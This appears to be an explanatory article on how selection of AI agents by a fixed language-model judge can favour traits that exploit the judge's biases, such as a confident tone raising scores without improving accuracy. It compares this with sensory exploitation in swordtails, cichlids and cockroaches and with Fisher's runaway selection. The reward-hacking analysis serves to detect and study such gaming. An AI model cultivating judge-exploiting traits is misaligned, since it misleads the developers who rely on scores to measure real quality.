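# Selection by a Fixed AI Judge and the Evolution of Judge-Exploiting Traits

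## How a model judge selects among AI agents

A language-model judge is a large language model that rates or compares the work of other AI systems. Developers use judges to rank models, filter training data and decide which versions of an AI agent to keep. An agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. When a judge selects which versions to keep, and altered copies of those versions go back to the same judge, the process resembles selection in biology because the versions differ, only some are copied, and the copies inherit the traits that got them selected. The surviving versions will tend to score well. They may also do the task better, or they may only have become better at getting high scores from the judge.

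### What a judge does

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) represents the simplest kind of judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item under evaluation, C is the material that comes with it (instructions, a marking scheme, sometimes a correct answer), and ŷ is the verdict. This judge receives only x and C, so if an agent reports that it has repaired a file, the judge can read the report but cannot open the file. Some newer judges run their own checks before deciding, and the survey is mainly about these.

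The judge's verdict can take several forms. In single scoring, the judge reads one candidate and returns a number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, in which the judge must give its reasoning and then a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two candidates and names the better one. The order of the two can sway the result, so evaluators often run the comparison twice with the order swapped and record a tie if the answers conflict (Li, Jiang and colleagues, *From Generation to Judgment*, 2024). A judge can also rank a longer list or pick a few candidates from it.

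Checklists, usually called rubrics, break the verdict into parts. Each task comes with a set of weighted criteria, and the judge answers yes or no to each. Undesirable features carry negative weights. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, add up the weights of the criteria answered yes and divide by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric for a report gives 3 points for sourcing every figure, 2 for answering the question asked and −4 for an invented citation. A report that does all three scores (3 + 2 − 4) / 5, or 0.2. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives credit for avoiding undesirable features and divides by the sum of all the weights, ignoring their signs, so the same yes-or-no answers would give a score of 5/9, or about 0.56.

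A reward model, a network trained to output a score directly, does the same job as a judge and can fail in the same ways.

Developers use a model judge because many tasks have no automatic test. A program can compare a sum with an answer key or run code against unit tests. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a task where neither method works, which is rewriting search queries for a financial services firm. The quality of a rewrite depends on regulation, the firm's own vocabulary and the meaning of its documents. It is a matter of degree that only a specialist can judge, and specialists don't have time to grade as many outputs as training requires. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) says that the vast majority of real-world tasks also lack an automatic test. Older automatic metrics, which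 count the words an output shares with a reference text, can't be used without such a text and handle open-ended writing badly. A model judge can apply written instructions to any number of outputs at machine speed. It often has no correct answer to compare them against, in which case it is called a reference-free judge.

### One generation of selection

*Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents MADE, a system in which a judge entirely replaces the automatic test that earlier evolutionary systems depended on.

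Before the first round, a language model splits the user's request into requirements that a judge can check. For a chart, these might be that it is a scatter plot and that it has a title. A second model, the creator, then writes several candidate solutions. The system runs each candidate to produce output the judge can inspect, and eliminates any that fail to run. The judge scores each remaining candidate 0 or 1 on every requirement and adds written comments on what is missing. A candidate's fitness is the share of requirements it meets. The top half become parents, and the best pass unchanged into the next generation. The creator fills the remaining places by rewriting the parents using the judge's comments, and the judge then scores the whole new population. The experiments used a population of four candidates, three rounds, a small model as creator and a stronger one as judge.

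Mutations in nature occur without regard to what selection will favour, but a model that rewrites a program reads it first and edits it with a purpose, as *EvoMaestro* (2026) notes of evolutionary search over programs. In MADE, the model also reads the judge's criticism, so the judge influences which variants appear as well as which survive. If the judge wrongly favours some trait, its comments can lead the model to add that trait before any score has an effect.

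A fixed judge is one whose weights, instructions and criteria stay the same while the candidates change. In *JET*, for example, Teng, Cai and An (2026) first developed a judge on records of an agent shopping for clothes in a simulated store, where they knew the true reward for each attempt. They then froze the judge, including its code, and used it to guide the evolution of agent programs that shop for other goods. Even a fixed judge can score the same text differently each time if it uses a language model.

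### Four places where the loop runs

The loop turns up in four settings, and the thing that passes from one round to the next differs in each.

In best-of-N selection, the simplest form, the system produces N candidates, the judge scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) applies this to whole agent runs, so the judge chooses among complete records of searching and tool use. Selection doesn't change the model that produced the candidates, so the next request starts from the same mix of good and bad traits. A trait that the judge scores highly can win every time without becoming more common among the candidates, unless someone trains a model on the winners.

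Evolutionary search over prompts or programs is the setting closest to biology. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) treats prompts as "genes" in a population. Some survive a fitness test, and a language model merges pairs of them and rephrases others. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), the genome is the text of the prompt, though fitness comes from an automatic metric. Teng and colleagues evolve code. In each round, a model proposes rewrites of the current best agent program, every rewrite attempts all the tasks, and the best rewrite replaces the current program only if its average score from the judge is higher. The underlying language model never changes. Descendants inherit text, which can include any sentence or line of code from a surviving parent, even one that contributed nothing.

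A skill library is a store of reusable instructions or small programs that an agent consults when it meets a new task. The agent's weights stay frozen here too, and the library is what persists. *Selm* (2026) lists the operations on such a store as add, edit, upvote, downvote and delete. Systems differ a good deal in what the judge has in front of it when it decides:

- *SkillCenter* (2026) admits a new skill if a model rates it at least 3 out of 5 on a written rubric.
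- In the system of Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSpatial*, a judge examines the logs each time the agent applies a skill and records support, contradiction or insufficient evidence. New skills stay provisional until support accumulates, and contradiction can lead to revision or suspension. No correct answers enter the process.
- Hu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBrew*, rerun the task with the skill removed and compare the rewards before a model decides to keep, rewrite or remove it.

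The evidence in SkillBrew comes from what happened to the task reward, which leaves much less room for a skill that merely reads well.

Training on a judge's preferences changes the model itself. In a widely used method, group relative policy optimization, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and the judge scores each one. The method subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely. The answers are discarded, and the next round starts from the slightly altered weights. This makes a trait harder to locate than in the other settings. A developer can read a prompt and delete a bad sentence, but a habit learned in training is spread across the weights and may show up on tasks the judge never scored.

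### Quality, bias and the trait that exploits it

Suppose a company runs an agent that writes market reports and wants those reports to be accurate. Accuracy is then the intended quality, which is what the people in charge of the selection want, as distinct from the score. Some variants of the agent are prompted to check each figure against its source, and others are prompted to write firmly and leave out hedges. The judge sees only the finished reports and gives higher marks for accuracy and for confidence.

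The tone of a report does not affect whether its figures are right, so the extra marks for confidence are a judge bias, meaning a consistent change in the score caused by a feature that does not affect intended quality. The instruction to write firmly is a judge-exploiting trait because it raises the score through this bias and is inheritable, as part of the prompt that passes to the agent's copies. This can happen without the agent knowing anything about the judge or anyone intending it. Zhao and colleagues raise the same possibility for their own system, where evolution could produce solutions that "merely cater to LLM biases".

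Both kinds of variant gain marks and look equally successful from their scores alone. A firm tone could be useful evidence of care if only careful variants adopted it, but it can mislead the judge when a variant sounds firm without being careful.

### Random error and consistent error

Most of a judge's mistakes do not select for traits that exploit it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Given whether an answer is correct, a random error does not depend on anything else about the question or the answer. A systematic error depends on some other feature of them, such as a keyword or a format. A model can learn to exploit systematic errors by producing that feature, but it cannot learn to trigger random ones.

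Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, give the algebra for random error. Let ρ⁺ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. If an accepted answer scores 1 and a rejected one scores 0, right answers average 1 − ρ⁻ and wrong answers average ρ⁺, so the advantage of being right is 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. Right answers therefore score higher on average as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. For example, if a judge randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, right answers average 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, an advantage of 0.7 compared with 1 under an error-free judge.

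Averaging a judge's scores reduces random error but not consistent error. If a judge's scores for a report have a standard deviation of one point, the average of a hundred independent readings has a standard deviation of only a tenth of a point. If the judge also adds half a point for a confident tone, the average still includes that half point. Inheritance has a similar effect. A mediocre variant with a lucky score may survive a round, but its copies get new random errors in the next round, while copies of a confident variant get the extra half point again.

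Judges vary in how repeatable their scores are. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran each judge ten times on the same outputs and compared three judges. Scores from one judge had a standard deviation of roughly 0.04 to 0.05 across runs, depending on the metric. The spread between judges was 0.10 to 0.22, and one judge's average on a measure of faithfulness to the source was 0.075 higher than another's.

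A consistent difference between judges may be harmless. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) models each judge as having a fixed offset, a general leniency or strictness that does not average out over more tasks. This offset is a serious problem when comparing scores from different judges, but a smaller one when a single judge scores every candidate. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits a score into the true quality of the response, an offset that is the same for every response to a given prompt, and an error that varies with the response. The offset cancels when the judge picks a winner, because every candidate receives it. With a pass mark, such as SkillCenter's 3 out of 5, leniency lets more candidates through but does not reorder them. Selection can build only on the part of the error that varies between candidates for a reason they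 can inherit.

### Telling real gains from apparent ones

The question is when selection by a fixed judge makes agents better at the intended work, and when it only raises their scores. To show that a particular system has only raised scores, an investigator needs a bias in the judge, a trait in the candidates that triggers it, and a test of intended quality that is hidden from both the judge and the selection process.

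A bias in the judge and a trait in the agents that exploits it need separate evidence. An investigator can test for the bias by changing only the tone of a report and having the judge score it again. This test does not show that any variant in the population writes in that tone, or that its copies would too.

A hidden check from outside the judging is necessary because the scores alone cannot distinguish a population that has improved from one that has found a weakness in the judge. Afrin and Shihab show formally that if true quality is higher than assumed for some responses and the judge's error is lower by the same amount, the scores are identical. Adding more judges does not help if they share the error. Teng and colleagues used the true rewards for clothing to develop their judge, but withheld the true rewards for the other goods until the agent programs had finished evolving.

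One summary of the result is the judge–truth gap, the share of candidates that the judge accepts minus the share that pass the hidden check. If the judge accepts 80 reports out of 100 and 55 are accurate, the gap is 25 points. Good reports that the judge wrongly rejects offset bad ones that it wrongly accepts, so the gap can be zero even when the judge makes many errors of both kinds. The gap should therefore be reported with the false-positive rate. It should also be compared with its starting value, because a judge makes mistakes before any selection has taken place. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) accounts for these initial mistakes by tracking the share of outputs that follow a given pattern and that the judge approves even though they are wrong by the answer key. It counts a pattern as exploited only when that share has risen at least five percentage points above its initial level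 in two consecutive evaluations.

Good hidden checks are hardest to find for open-ended tasks, where model judges are most needed. Egashira and colleagues chose arithmetic because a computer can supply the right answer at every step, but such a task doesn't need a model judge. For open-ended work, researchers often use a second, stronger model as the check. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, train models on one judge's scores for medical and scientific answers and grade the results with a larger model reserved for that purpose. Plesner and colleagues use three frontier models from different companies as references, and warn that these may share biases with the judges used in training. If all of them favor a confident tone, answers that have only become more confident will appear to be more accurate.

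## Animal signals that exploit the receiver's senses

An instruction to write firmly can raise an agent's score only if the judge already favours confidence. Biologists find that in courtship, too, a preference can exist before the trait that exploits it. The signaller, the animal that displays, corresponds to a candidate, and the receiver, the animal that responds, corresponds to a judge. In sensory exploitation, a signal evolves because it triggers a response that the receiver already had for other reasons, such as finding food or avoiding predators.

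In one alternative explanation of male ornaments, females use an ornament as evidence of a male's health, so the ornament appears first and the preference for it evolves afterwards. In another, runaway selection, the two evolve together. Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Endless forms of sexual selection*, argue that a bias in the receiver is enough to start an ornament and keep exaggerating it, even if the receiver does not evolve in response. They suggest treating this as the null model, which researchers should rule out before turning to more complicated explanations. A fixed AI judge is such a receiver because it does not change in response to the traits it selects.

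### Testing which came first

Researchers cannot observe how extinct ancestors chose mates, so they compare living relatives to test whether a preference is older than the ornament it favors. They use a family tree to work out on which branch the ornament appeared. Then they choose a species from a branch that split off earlier, whose males lack the ornament, and add an artificial one to some of those males. If females prefer the altered males, the simplest explanation is that the common ancestor already had the preference. *The Phylogenetic Distribution of a Female Preference* (Basolo, 1996) uses swordtail fish to show how much such tests depend on a reliable family tree.

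The inference can fail if the preference arose separately in each species, or if the males' ancestors had the ornament and lost it. It can also fail if preferences and ornaments both change many times between one split in the evolutionary tree and the next. Every living species will then have a matching preference and ornament, and sensory exploitation will look the same as the two evolving together.

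Male swordtails have a long, coloured extension of the tail fin, called the sword. Male platyfish, which belong to the same genus, *Xiphophorus*, have no sword. In 1990 Alexandra Basolo attached artificial swords to male platyfish and found that females spent more time with them than with ordinary males. This result alone would be weak evidence that the preference evolved before the sword, since platyfish might have had sworded ancestors. But females of *Priapella olmecae*, whose genus split off before the sword appeared, also prefer males with swords.

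The preference has changed since then. In *Evolutionary change in a receiver bias* (1998), Basolo found it significantly stronger in *Priapella* than in the green swordtail, whose males have swords. Swordtail females may have become less responsive after swords appeared, or *Priapella* females may have become more responsive. A bias can also oppose a new trait. In *Female discrimination against sworded males in a poeciliid fish* (2002), Basolo reports that females of another relative, *Heterandria bimaculata*, prefer males without swords, whatever the sword's length.

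Females could also prefer males with swords because a sword makes a male look larger. Rosenthal and Evans (1998), in *Female preference for swords in Xiphophorus helleri reflects a bias for large apparent size*, tested this by showing female green swordtails video images of males. The females no longer preferred the male with a sword after Rosenthal and Evans enlarged the swordless male to make up for the missing length. A sword without a fish attracted them no more than an empty background did. These results fit a general preference for large males.

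The review *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* (Ord, 2026) accepts this explanation and calls the sword a "cheat". Physiology limits how large a male can grow, and a sword makes him look larger without a larger body. Ord identifies the same cheat in male sailfin mollies, which have an enlarged back fin, and in male mosquitofish, which have a large gonopodium, the fin they use to transfer sperm. When researchers digitally added swords to male mollies on video, females preferred those males, although mollies have never evolved a sword. One bias can support several ornaments, and the one that evolves depends on which variations the males produce. An ornament's details can also matter. *The perceptual effects of signal components* (2025) reports that female swordtails rely on the black lines along the sword's edges to discriminate between displays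 of different sizes.

In African cichlid fish, researchers have also found a likely origin for the bias. Female haplochromines, a group of about 1,500 cichlid species, carry their eggs in their mouths. In most of these species, males have egg-like yellow, orange or red spots on the anal fin. After laying, the female gathers her eggs and then snaps at the male's spots, which brings her mouth close to the opening where he releases sperm.

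Egger, Klaefiger and colleagues (2011), in *A Sensory Bias Has Triggered the Evolution of Egg-Spots in Cichlid Fishes*, studied *Pseudocrenilabrus multicolor*, an early-branching haplochromine cichlid whose males have no egg-spots and whose ancestors presumably never had them. They showed each of 20 females two moving images of the same male, one with an egg-spot digitally added to a fin. The spot covered less than 1% of the male's side, but the females spent more time near that image and followed its movements more often. In a separate test with 15 females, removing the males' natural red fringe from the same fin made no difference, so females do not react to every change in the fin's colour.

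The team then looked for the bias outside courtship. At Lake Tanganyika they showed dots in five colours to fish from several species and counted the pecks at each colour. All four haplochromine species preferred yellow, orange or red, and so did most of the species from older branches. Three species pecked most at green, two of them by small margins (30 pecks to 29 for orange in one, 11 to 8 for yellow in the other). The preference for yellow, orange or red appeared in males as well as females, and in species that lay their eggs on hard surfaces and do not carry them. Egger and colleagues therefore doubt that it began as a way for females to recognise their own eggs. They think it more likely began with nutritious food rich in the same kind of pigment, such as shrimps, algae and fish eggs. The pecking test did not measure mate choice, so the argument that the bias affects mate choice depends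 on the experiment with the painted spot.

Some new signals succeed without fitting the sensory-bias hypothesis. In Hawaii, a new form of male Pacific field cricket produces a purring song. Tinghitella, Broder and colleagues (2021), in *Responses of intended and unintended receivers to a novel sexual signal*, found that females respond to the purr, but their preferences do not follow the pattern the hypothesis predicts. A new trait's success therefore does not by itself show that the trait exploits an old bias.

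### A courtship gift that works through appetite

A male German cockroach courts by raising his wings to expose glands on his back. The glands secrete a mixture of sugars and fatty compounds that stimulates feeding. The female has to climb onto his back to eat it, which puts her in position to mate. The glands' small openings slow her feeding, so she stays there longer.

In *Nutritional condition affects tergal gland secretion and courtship success of male cockroaches*, McPherson, Wada-Katsumata and colleagues (2022) blocked the main gland openings of 20 males with glue. Only a tenth of these males mated, whereas all the males in the two comparison groups did. One comparison group was untreated, and the other had glue beside the openings.

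McPherson and colleagues also tested whether the secretion nourishes the female. They gave females water but no food and housed each with two males, which they had altered to prevent mating and replaced every day. Females lived 15.0 days on average with males whose glands worked and 13.2 days with males whose glands were blocked, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.084). With 59 females, the experiment might have missed a small benefit, but the food value is clearly minor compared with the effect on mating.

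The secretion does carry some information about the male. Of the males that had eaten normally for a week, 73.9% mated, compared with 48.3% of those that had starved. Starved males began courting just as quickly, but females spent less time feeding on their secretion. A trait can therefore exploit a bias and still reflect the signaller's condition to some degree. McPherson and colleagues did not investigate whether the females' appetite is older than the glands, so their study shows how the response works but not how it evolved.

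### From sensory trap to reliable signal

A sensory trap is a mating signal that copies something the receiver responds to for a different purpose. *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses* (Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how one such trap developed in splitfin fish. When it quivers, the yellow band on a male's tail looks like the damselfly larvae that females eat. Females that chased tail bands caught less real food, so females evolved to need a stronger stimulus before responding, and males evolved more exaggerated bands. Eventually females stopped treating the band as food. Because the band takes resources to produce, females now seem to benefit from using it to judge a male's quality.

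Fissette and colleagues studied 3kPZS, a chemical signal in the sea lamprey. Larvae release it, and adults migrating up rivers follow it to streams where larvae live. Mature males release it too, and mature females follow it to the males' nests. Some other lamprey species release 3kPZS only as larvae, which suggests that the response to larvae came first.

A mature female has at most a week to find a mate before she dies, and larvae often live close to the nests, so she could miss her chance to breed if she follows the wrong source. Earlier work found that females avoid this mistake using a second compound, PZS. Larvae release more PZS than 3kPZS, while males release far less. Mature females lose interest in 3kPZS when it comes with as much PZS or more. The male signal began as an imitation of the larval one and now leads females reliably to males, although this does not mean that it helps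 them choose the better mate.

The 2024 experiment tested whether females also make this distinction while they are still migrating and not yet ready to breed. The team released tagged females in a Michigan river below an island that splits the stream in two, and pumped different odours into the two channels. The females were attracted both to a mixture with ten times as much PZS as 3kPZS, as in larvae, and to one with a hundred times as much 3kPZS as PZS, as in males. They showed no preference when each channel carried one of the mixtures, but only 31 of the 140 females in that comparison entered either channel, so the test could have missed a modest preference. The females did prefer the complete natural odour of larvae to that of males, which Fissette and colleagues attributed to other attractive ingredients.

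Lampreys seem to have kept the old response for migration and added a distinction when breeding. Splitfins lost their feeding response to the yellow band. In both cases the signal became reliable because the receivers evolved.

### Neural networks as receivers

The closest biological counterpart to a model judge is an artificial neural network that represents an animal's visual system. In Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak's *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses* (1993), a small network learned to recognise male birds. Kamo (2000), in *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*, describes the design and an attempt to repeat the result.

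The network has a "retina" of 6 × 6 squares, ten units in a middle layer and one output unit, with 370 connections in all. A simple bird shape appears on the retina in black squares. In Kamo's version, each unit adds up its inputs xᵢ, multiplied by connection weights wᵢ, and gives an output of 1 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−a(Σwᵢxᵢ − h))),

where h is a threshold and a sets how sharply the probability rises around it. If the final unit gives a 1, the female accepts the male.

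Enquist and Arak used artificial selection to find weights that made a neural network accept an image of a long-tailed bird, representing its own species, and reject one of a short-tailed bird, representing another. When they showed it new images, the network responded even more strongly to tails longer than any it had seen in training. Ethologists call such an image a supernormal stimulus, and psychologists call the shift of the strongest response from the trained image to a more extreme one a peak shift.

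One explanation, which Kamo traces to the psychologist Kenneth Spence in 1937, combines an attraction with an avoidance. Suppose training on a tail of length two creates an attraction of 1 at that length, 0.6 one unit away and 0.13 two units away, and training on a tail of length one creates an avoidance that fades in the same way. The tail of length two then scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, while a tail of length three scores 0.6 − 0.13 = 0.47. The longer tail scores higher because it is further from the avoided length. If both tendencies are narrower, falling to 0.2 at one unit and almost to zero at two, the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, and the familiar tail scores higher.

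Kamo, Takuya Kubo and Yoh Iwasa could not reproduce the supernormal response. They bred a population of 20 networks for 10,000 generations. In each generation they showed every network 50 images of the correct male, 50 of the wrong male and 50 random patterns. A network gained a point each time it accepted the correct male and lost a point each time it accepted anything else. The ten best networks left two copies each, with small random changes to the weights. The final networks accepted the correct male 98.1% of the time and the wrong male 2.6% of the time. They also accepted males with longer tails often, but less often than the correct male, so a receiver like this would not select for exaggerated tails.

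The result depended on what the networks learned to reject. Kamo normally used the same 20 random patterns throughout. With new random patterns in every generation, the networks still accepted about 60% of random patterns and 20% of wrong males at the end. When the random patterns had only two black squares each, the networks accepted males with lengthened wings almost as often as correct males. Enquist and Arak had not described their training in detail, so Kamo could only guess that the results disagreed because their networks had not finished learning.

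A later simulation in the same thesis did produce exaggeration. A new network learned to recognise the current signal. Training then stopped, and the network chose between that signal and a mutated version. The winning signal passed to the next generation, where an untrained network replaced the old one and learned from scratch. Signals became more exaggerated under this scheme than when networks inherited their weights. Each network resembles a fixed judge while it is choosing, but a fixed judge is never retrained on the winners.

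In *Hidden preferences and the evolution of signals* (1993), Arak and Enquist argued more broadly that hidden preferences are unavoidable because signals can vary in so many ways. A hidden preference is a strong response to a stimulus that the receiver has never met, so it shows only when that stimulus appears. Kamo's small retina, a grid of 36 black or white squares, can show 2³⁶ images, or about 69 billion. The standard training used 84 of them: the correct male in 48 positions, the wrong male in 16, and 20 random patterns. Selection acted only on the responses to those 84, but the same weights also determined a response to every other image. Kamo's networks had hidden preferences in this sense because they accepted long-tailed males they had never seen, although the response was not supernormal.

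### Whether such small networks are informative

Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford criticized this work in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?* (1995). They argued that very small networks may differ from animals' recognition systems in important ways. The networks' responses to exaggerated signals might not closely match the peak shifts and supernormal responses that experimenters see in animals, and an apparent preference for symmetrical patterns might come from how the modellers set up the simulation. They accepted that more sophisticated networks reproduce known properties of real visual systems, but objected to drawing general principles of perception from networks with only a few units and connections.

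In 1994, Enquist and Arak simulated neural networks and coloured patterns evolving together, and the patterns became symmetrical. They concluded that symmetry is a by-product of having to recognise objects from any position and angle. Bullock and Cliff, in *The Role of 'Hidden Preferences' in the Artificial Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals*, repeated the simulation and also got symmetrical patterns. However, the original networks saw each pattern in only four orientations, a quarter-turn apart. When Bullock and Cliff used sixteen orientations, the patterns evolved towards a single bold colour, even if they started out symmetrical. The complex symmetry had come from limiting the patterns to quarter-turns, a restriction few animals would encounter in nature.

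Defenders of the simple models replied that the objection misses the models' purpose, which is to capture something common to all recognition systems. They argued that if even a very simple network responds strongly to traits it never evolved to recognise, the effect must be easy to produce. They also expected unexpected biases to be more frequent and more extensive in systems with more dimensions and more complex connections. This is a persuasive argument that hidden preferences exist, but it gives less support to claims about their direction, such as a preference for longer tails or symmetrical wings, because Kamo found, as did Bullock and Cliff, that the direction changed with details of the training.

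### When both sides evolve

In *The evolution of exploitation and honesty in animal communication*, Krakauer and Johnstone (1995) used neural networks to address an older disagreement. Some biologists expected signallers to keep deceiving receivers, while others expected receivers to attend only to signals too demanding to fake and so avoid deception.

In the simulations, honest signalling coexisted with some exploitation. Once signallers began to exploit a bias, it lasted only a short time because the receivers evolved, but selection and random drift kept producing new biases. The cost of signalling ensured that receivers still got some honest information, though it could not stop signallers from gaining short-term benefits through exploitation.

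Exploitation stayed limited even when signalling carried no fitness penalty. Without the penalty, selection could not keep signals honest, and receivers quickly evolved to ignore them. The receivers' hidden preferences then shrank, leaving signallers less to exploit. Exploitation lasted only where signals were informative enough for receivers to keep responding.

### A receiver that does not evolve

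A female's inherited preferences cannot evolve during a single mate-choice trial, so she is effectively a fixed receiver. In this respect, the fish experiments apply directly to a fixed judge. They show that a female can favour a trait the first time it appears, even if her ancestors never encountered it. Testing a judge only on existing candidates could miss a preference for a trait that has not yet appeared.

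The animal evidence is much weaker on what happens after many generations, because none of these species kept its preferences constant while the males evolved. Krakauer and Johnstone's simulations suggest two ways a fixed judge differs from receivers that evolve. In the simulations, signallers stopped exploiting each bias because the receivers changed. A fixed judge cannot learn to ignore an uninformative signal, so candidates can keep exploiting a bias for as long as developers use that judge. New biases also came from changes in the receivers. A fixed judge acquires none, so all its biases are present from the start, although many may stay hidden until a candidate triggers them. Both points are inferences, because both sides evolved in the simulations.

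How far selection exaggerates a trait under a fixed receiver depends on the shape of the receiver's response. Lindsay and colleagues distinguish a shifted peak, where the response is strongest beyond the familiar stimulus and then falls, from an open-ended response, which does not fall anywhere in the range tested. With a shifted peak, selection exaggerates the trait only up to the peak. With a response that keeps rising, exaggeration continues until something else limits it, such as disadvantages to the signaller or what the signaller can produce. Lindsay and colleagues recommend measuring responses at many points along the scale, as psychologists do. To test a judge that favours confidence, a developer could have it score versions of the same report written with ten degrees of confidence. Comparing only a hesitant version with a firm one would not show whether the scores level off.

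Living receivers may also avoid being misled by changing how they assess a signal. *Humans are not fooled by size illusions in attractiveness judgements* presents evidence that people see an optical illusion when making some kinds of judgement but not others. The paper argues that natural selection should have favoured methods of assessment that suppress illusions. A judge with fixed instructions and criteria can avoid an illusion only if those instructions happen to prevent it.

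We cannot predict a particular judge's biases from biology. Female *Heterandria bimaculata* avoid the swords that females of related species prefer, and neural networks that evolve to recognise the same target can develop quite different hidden preferences. A bias in one language model is a reason to test for it in another, but the second model may lack it or have the opposite bias.

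## Runaway selection and what a judge that never changes does instead

In runaway selection, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher set out in full in 1930, a preference and the ornament it favors evolve together. Females who prefer long tails have daughters who share the preference and sons with long tails, and over generations each trait can make the other more extreme. A fixed judge cannot be part of this process because nothing the candidates inherit changes its preferences, but selection by that judge can still make a trait much more extreme.

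### Fisher's feedback

Fisher's argument can start by supposing that males with slightly longer tails survive slightly better. Females who prefer them then have healthier offspring, so the preference spreads. Once the preference is common, long tails also bring extra matings, so tails evolve past the length that is best for survival. The process requires some initial preference, but a slight one may be enough because, as Day notes, a complete lack of preference is unstable.

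The feedback depends on genes that an animal carries without showing their effects. The son of a choosy mother and a long-tailed father tends to carry genes for the preference as well as for the tail, although he never uses the preference. If his tail wins him many mates, he spreads both. The preference becomes more common even if choosy females have no more offspring than other females, and long tails then bring even more matings. Tails stop getting longer when the harm to a male's survival outweighs the benefit of extra matings.

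UC Santa Cruz's *Runaway Sexual Selection* gives a simple example with animals that have one copy of each gene. Suppose half the males have ornaments, and half the females mate only with ornamented males while the rest mate with either kind. Ornamented males then get three-quarters of the matings, so their average fitness is 3/2, compared with 1/2 for plain males.

The same arithmetic shows how the two genes become linked. Suppose they start out independent, and each offspring inherits each gene from either parent at random. In the next generation, 55% of the animals with the ornament gene also have the gene for choosiness, compared with 42% of the animals without it. Ornamented males now pass on choosiness more often than plain males do. One generation later, the frequency of the choosiness gene has risen from 50% to about 51%, even though choosy and non-choosy females had the same number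 of offspring.

### The condition for a runaway

Fisher described the process in words. Mark Kirkpatrick told Sridhar in *Revisiting Kirkpatrick 1982* that he began working on a model when a fellow graduate student asked for help understanding Fisher's pages. His model had two genes, like the example above. Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, point out that two-gene models cannot produce a runaway trait. Once every male has the ornament gene, the ornament cannot grow any further.

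Russell Lande's 1981 model instead treats the ornament and the preference as continuous traits, each affected by many genes. Let z̄ be the average ornament and ȳ the average preference. Their changes in one generation are

Δz̄ = ½Gβ and Δȳ = ½Bβ,

where β is the total force of selection on the ornament, G is the genetic variance in the ornament and B is the genetic covariance between ornament and preference. The half appears because only males display the ornament, so selection acts on one parent. Nothing selects the preference directly in this basic model. It changes only because B connects it to the ornament.

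The force β combines the pull of female choice with the drag of natural selection. In the notation of *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition*, b is the strength of sexual selection, c is the strength of natural selection and θ is the ornament size that is best for survival. For one common type of preference, the two forces balance when

z̄ = θ + (b/c)ȳ.

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation, so the model has a line of equilibria. A population near the line may move towards it or away from it. The population runs away if

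(B/G)b > c.

Each extra unit of ornament brings B/G units of preference, which adds (B/G)b to the pull, while the drag grows by c. Suppose b is 1 and c is 0.5. If B/G is 0.3, each extra unit of ornament reduces the net force by 0.2, and the population settles. If B/G is 0.7, each extra unit increases the net force by 0.2, and both traits change faster and faster. Lande and Arnold (1985) found that the condition for runaway stays the same when females also have a version of the male trait, provided that only mate choice links the genes for the trait and the preference.

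Mead and Arnold stress that populations can reach exaggerated ornaments by moving towards a stable equilibrium as well as by a runaway, so an extreme ornament is not evidence of a runaway. They think the equilibrium route may be more common in nature because it needs less extreme genetic values.

Simulation results depend heavily on the assumptions. In *Evolution of female multiple mating*, neither the display nor the preference had any cost, and both rose to the program's maximum in every run. This fits the condition, because any positive B is enough when c is zero. By contrast, *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* applied Lande's equations to the genetic values in each simulated generation from 100 to 10,000, and for one type of preference the equations did not predict a runaway in any run.

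The shape of the preference also affects how likely a runaway is. Hall, Kirkpatrick and West compared the three types in Lande's paper and found that open-ended preferences, where more is always better, are particularly prone to a runaway. Absolute preferences, where each female has a favourite value, lead to a runaway only if there are very large differences between females. Direct selection on the preference makes a runaway less likely but doesn't rule it out.

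### Selection without the feedback

A fixed judge corresponds to Lande's model with B set to zero, because the prompts, code or weights that candidates pass on don't contain the judge's preference. The second equation becomes Δȳ = 0, and the condition for a runaway becomes 0 > c, which is never true. If the trait also puts candidates at a disadvantage in selection, the population settles where that disadvantage balances the judge's preference. If it doesn't, the judge's preference produces constant directional selection, and the trait grows at a steady rate as long as new variation lasts and the judge's response keeps rising.

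Miller and Todd (1993), in *Evolutionary wanderlust*, similarly distinguish adapting to a fitness function that programmers fix in advance from adapting to mates whose preferences also evolve. They simulated 100 individuals with two traits, each of whom inherited a preferred direction, such as "larger on both traits". All the preferences pointed the same way at the start. After ten generations the population had moved that way, but the preferences had begun to spread out. Over longer periods the population wandered, often climbing peaks that natural selection favoured but seldom staying on them. Lande's successors found that ornaments can also grow and shrink in an endless cycle, which again requires a changing preference. A fixed judge always favours the same direction, so changes in its taste can't cause either the wandering or the cycles.

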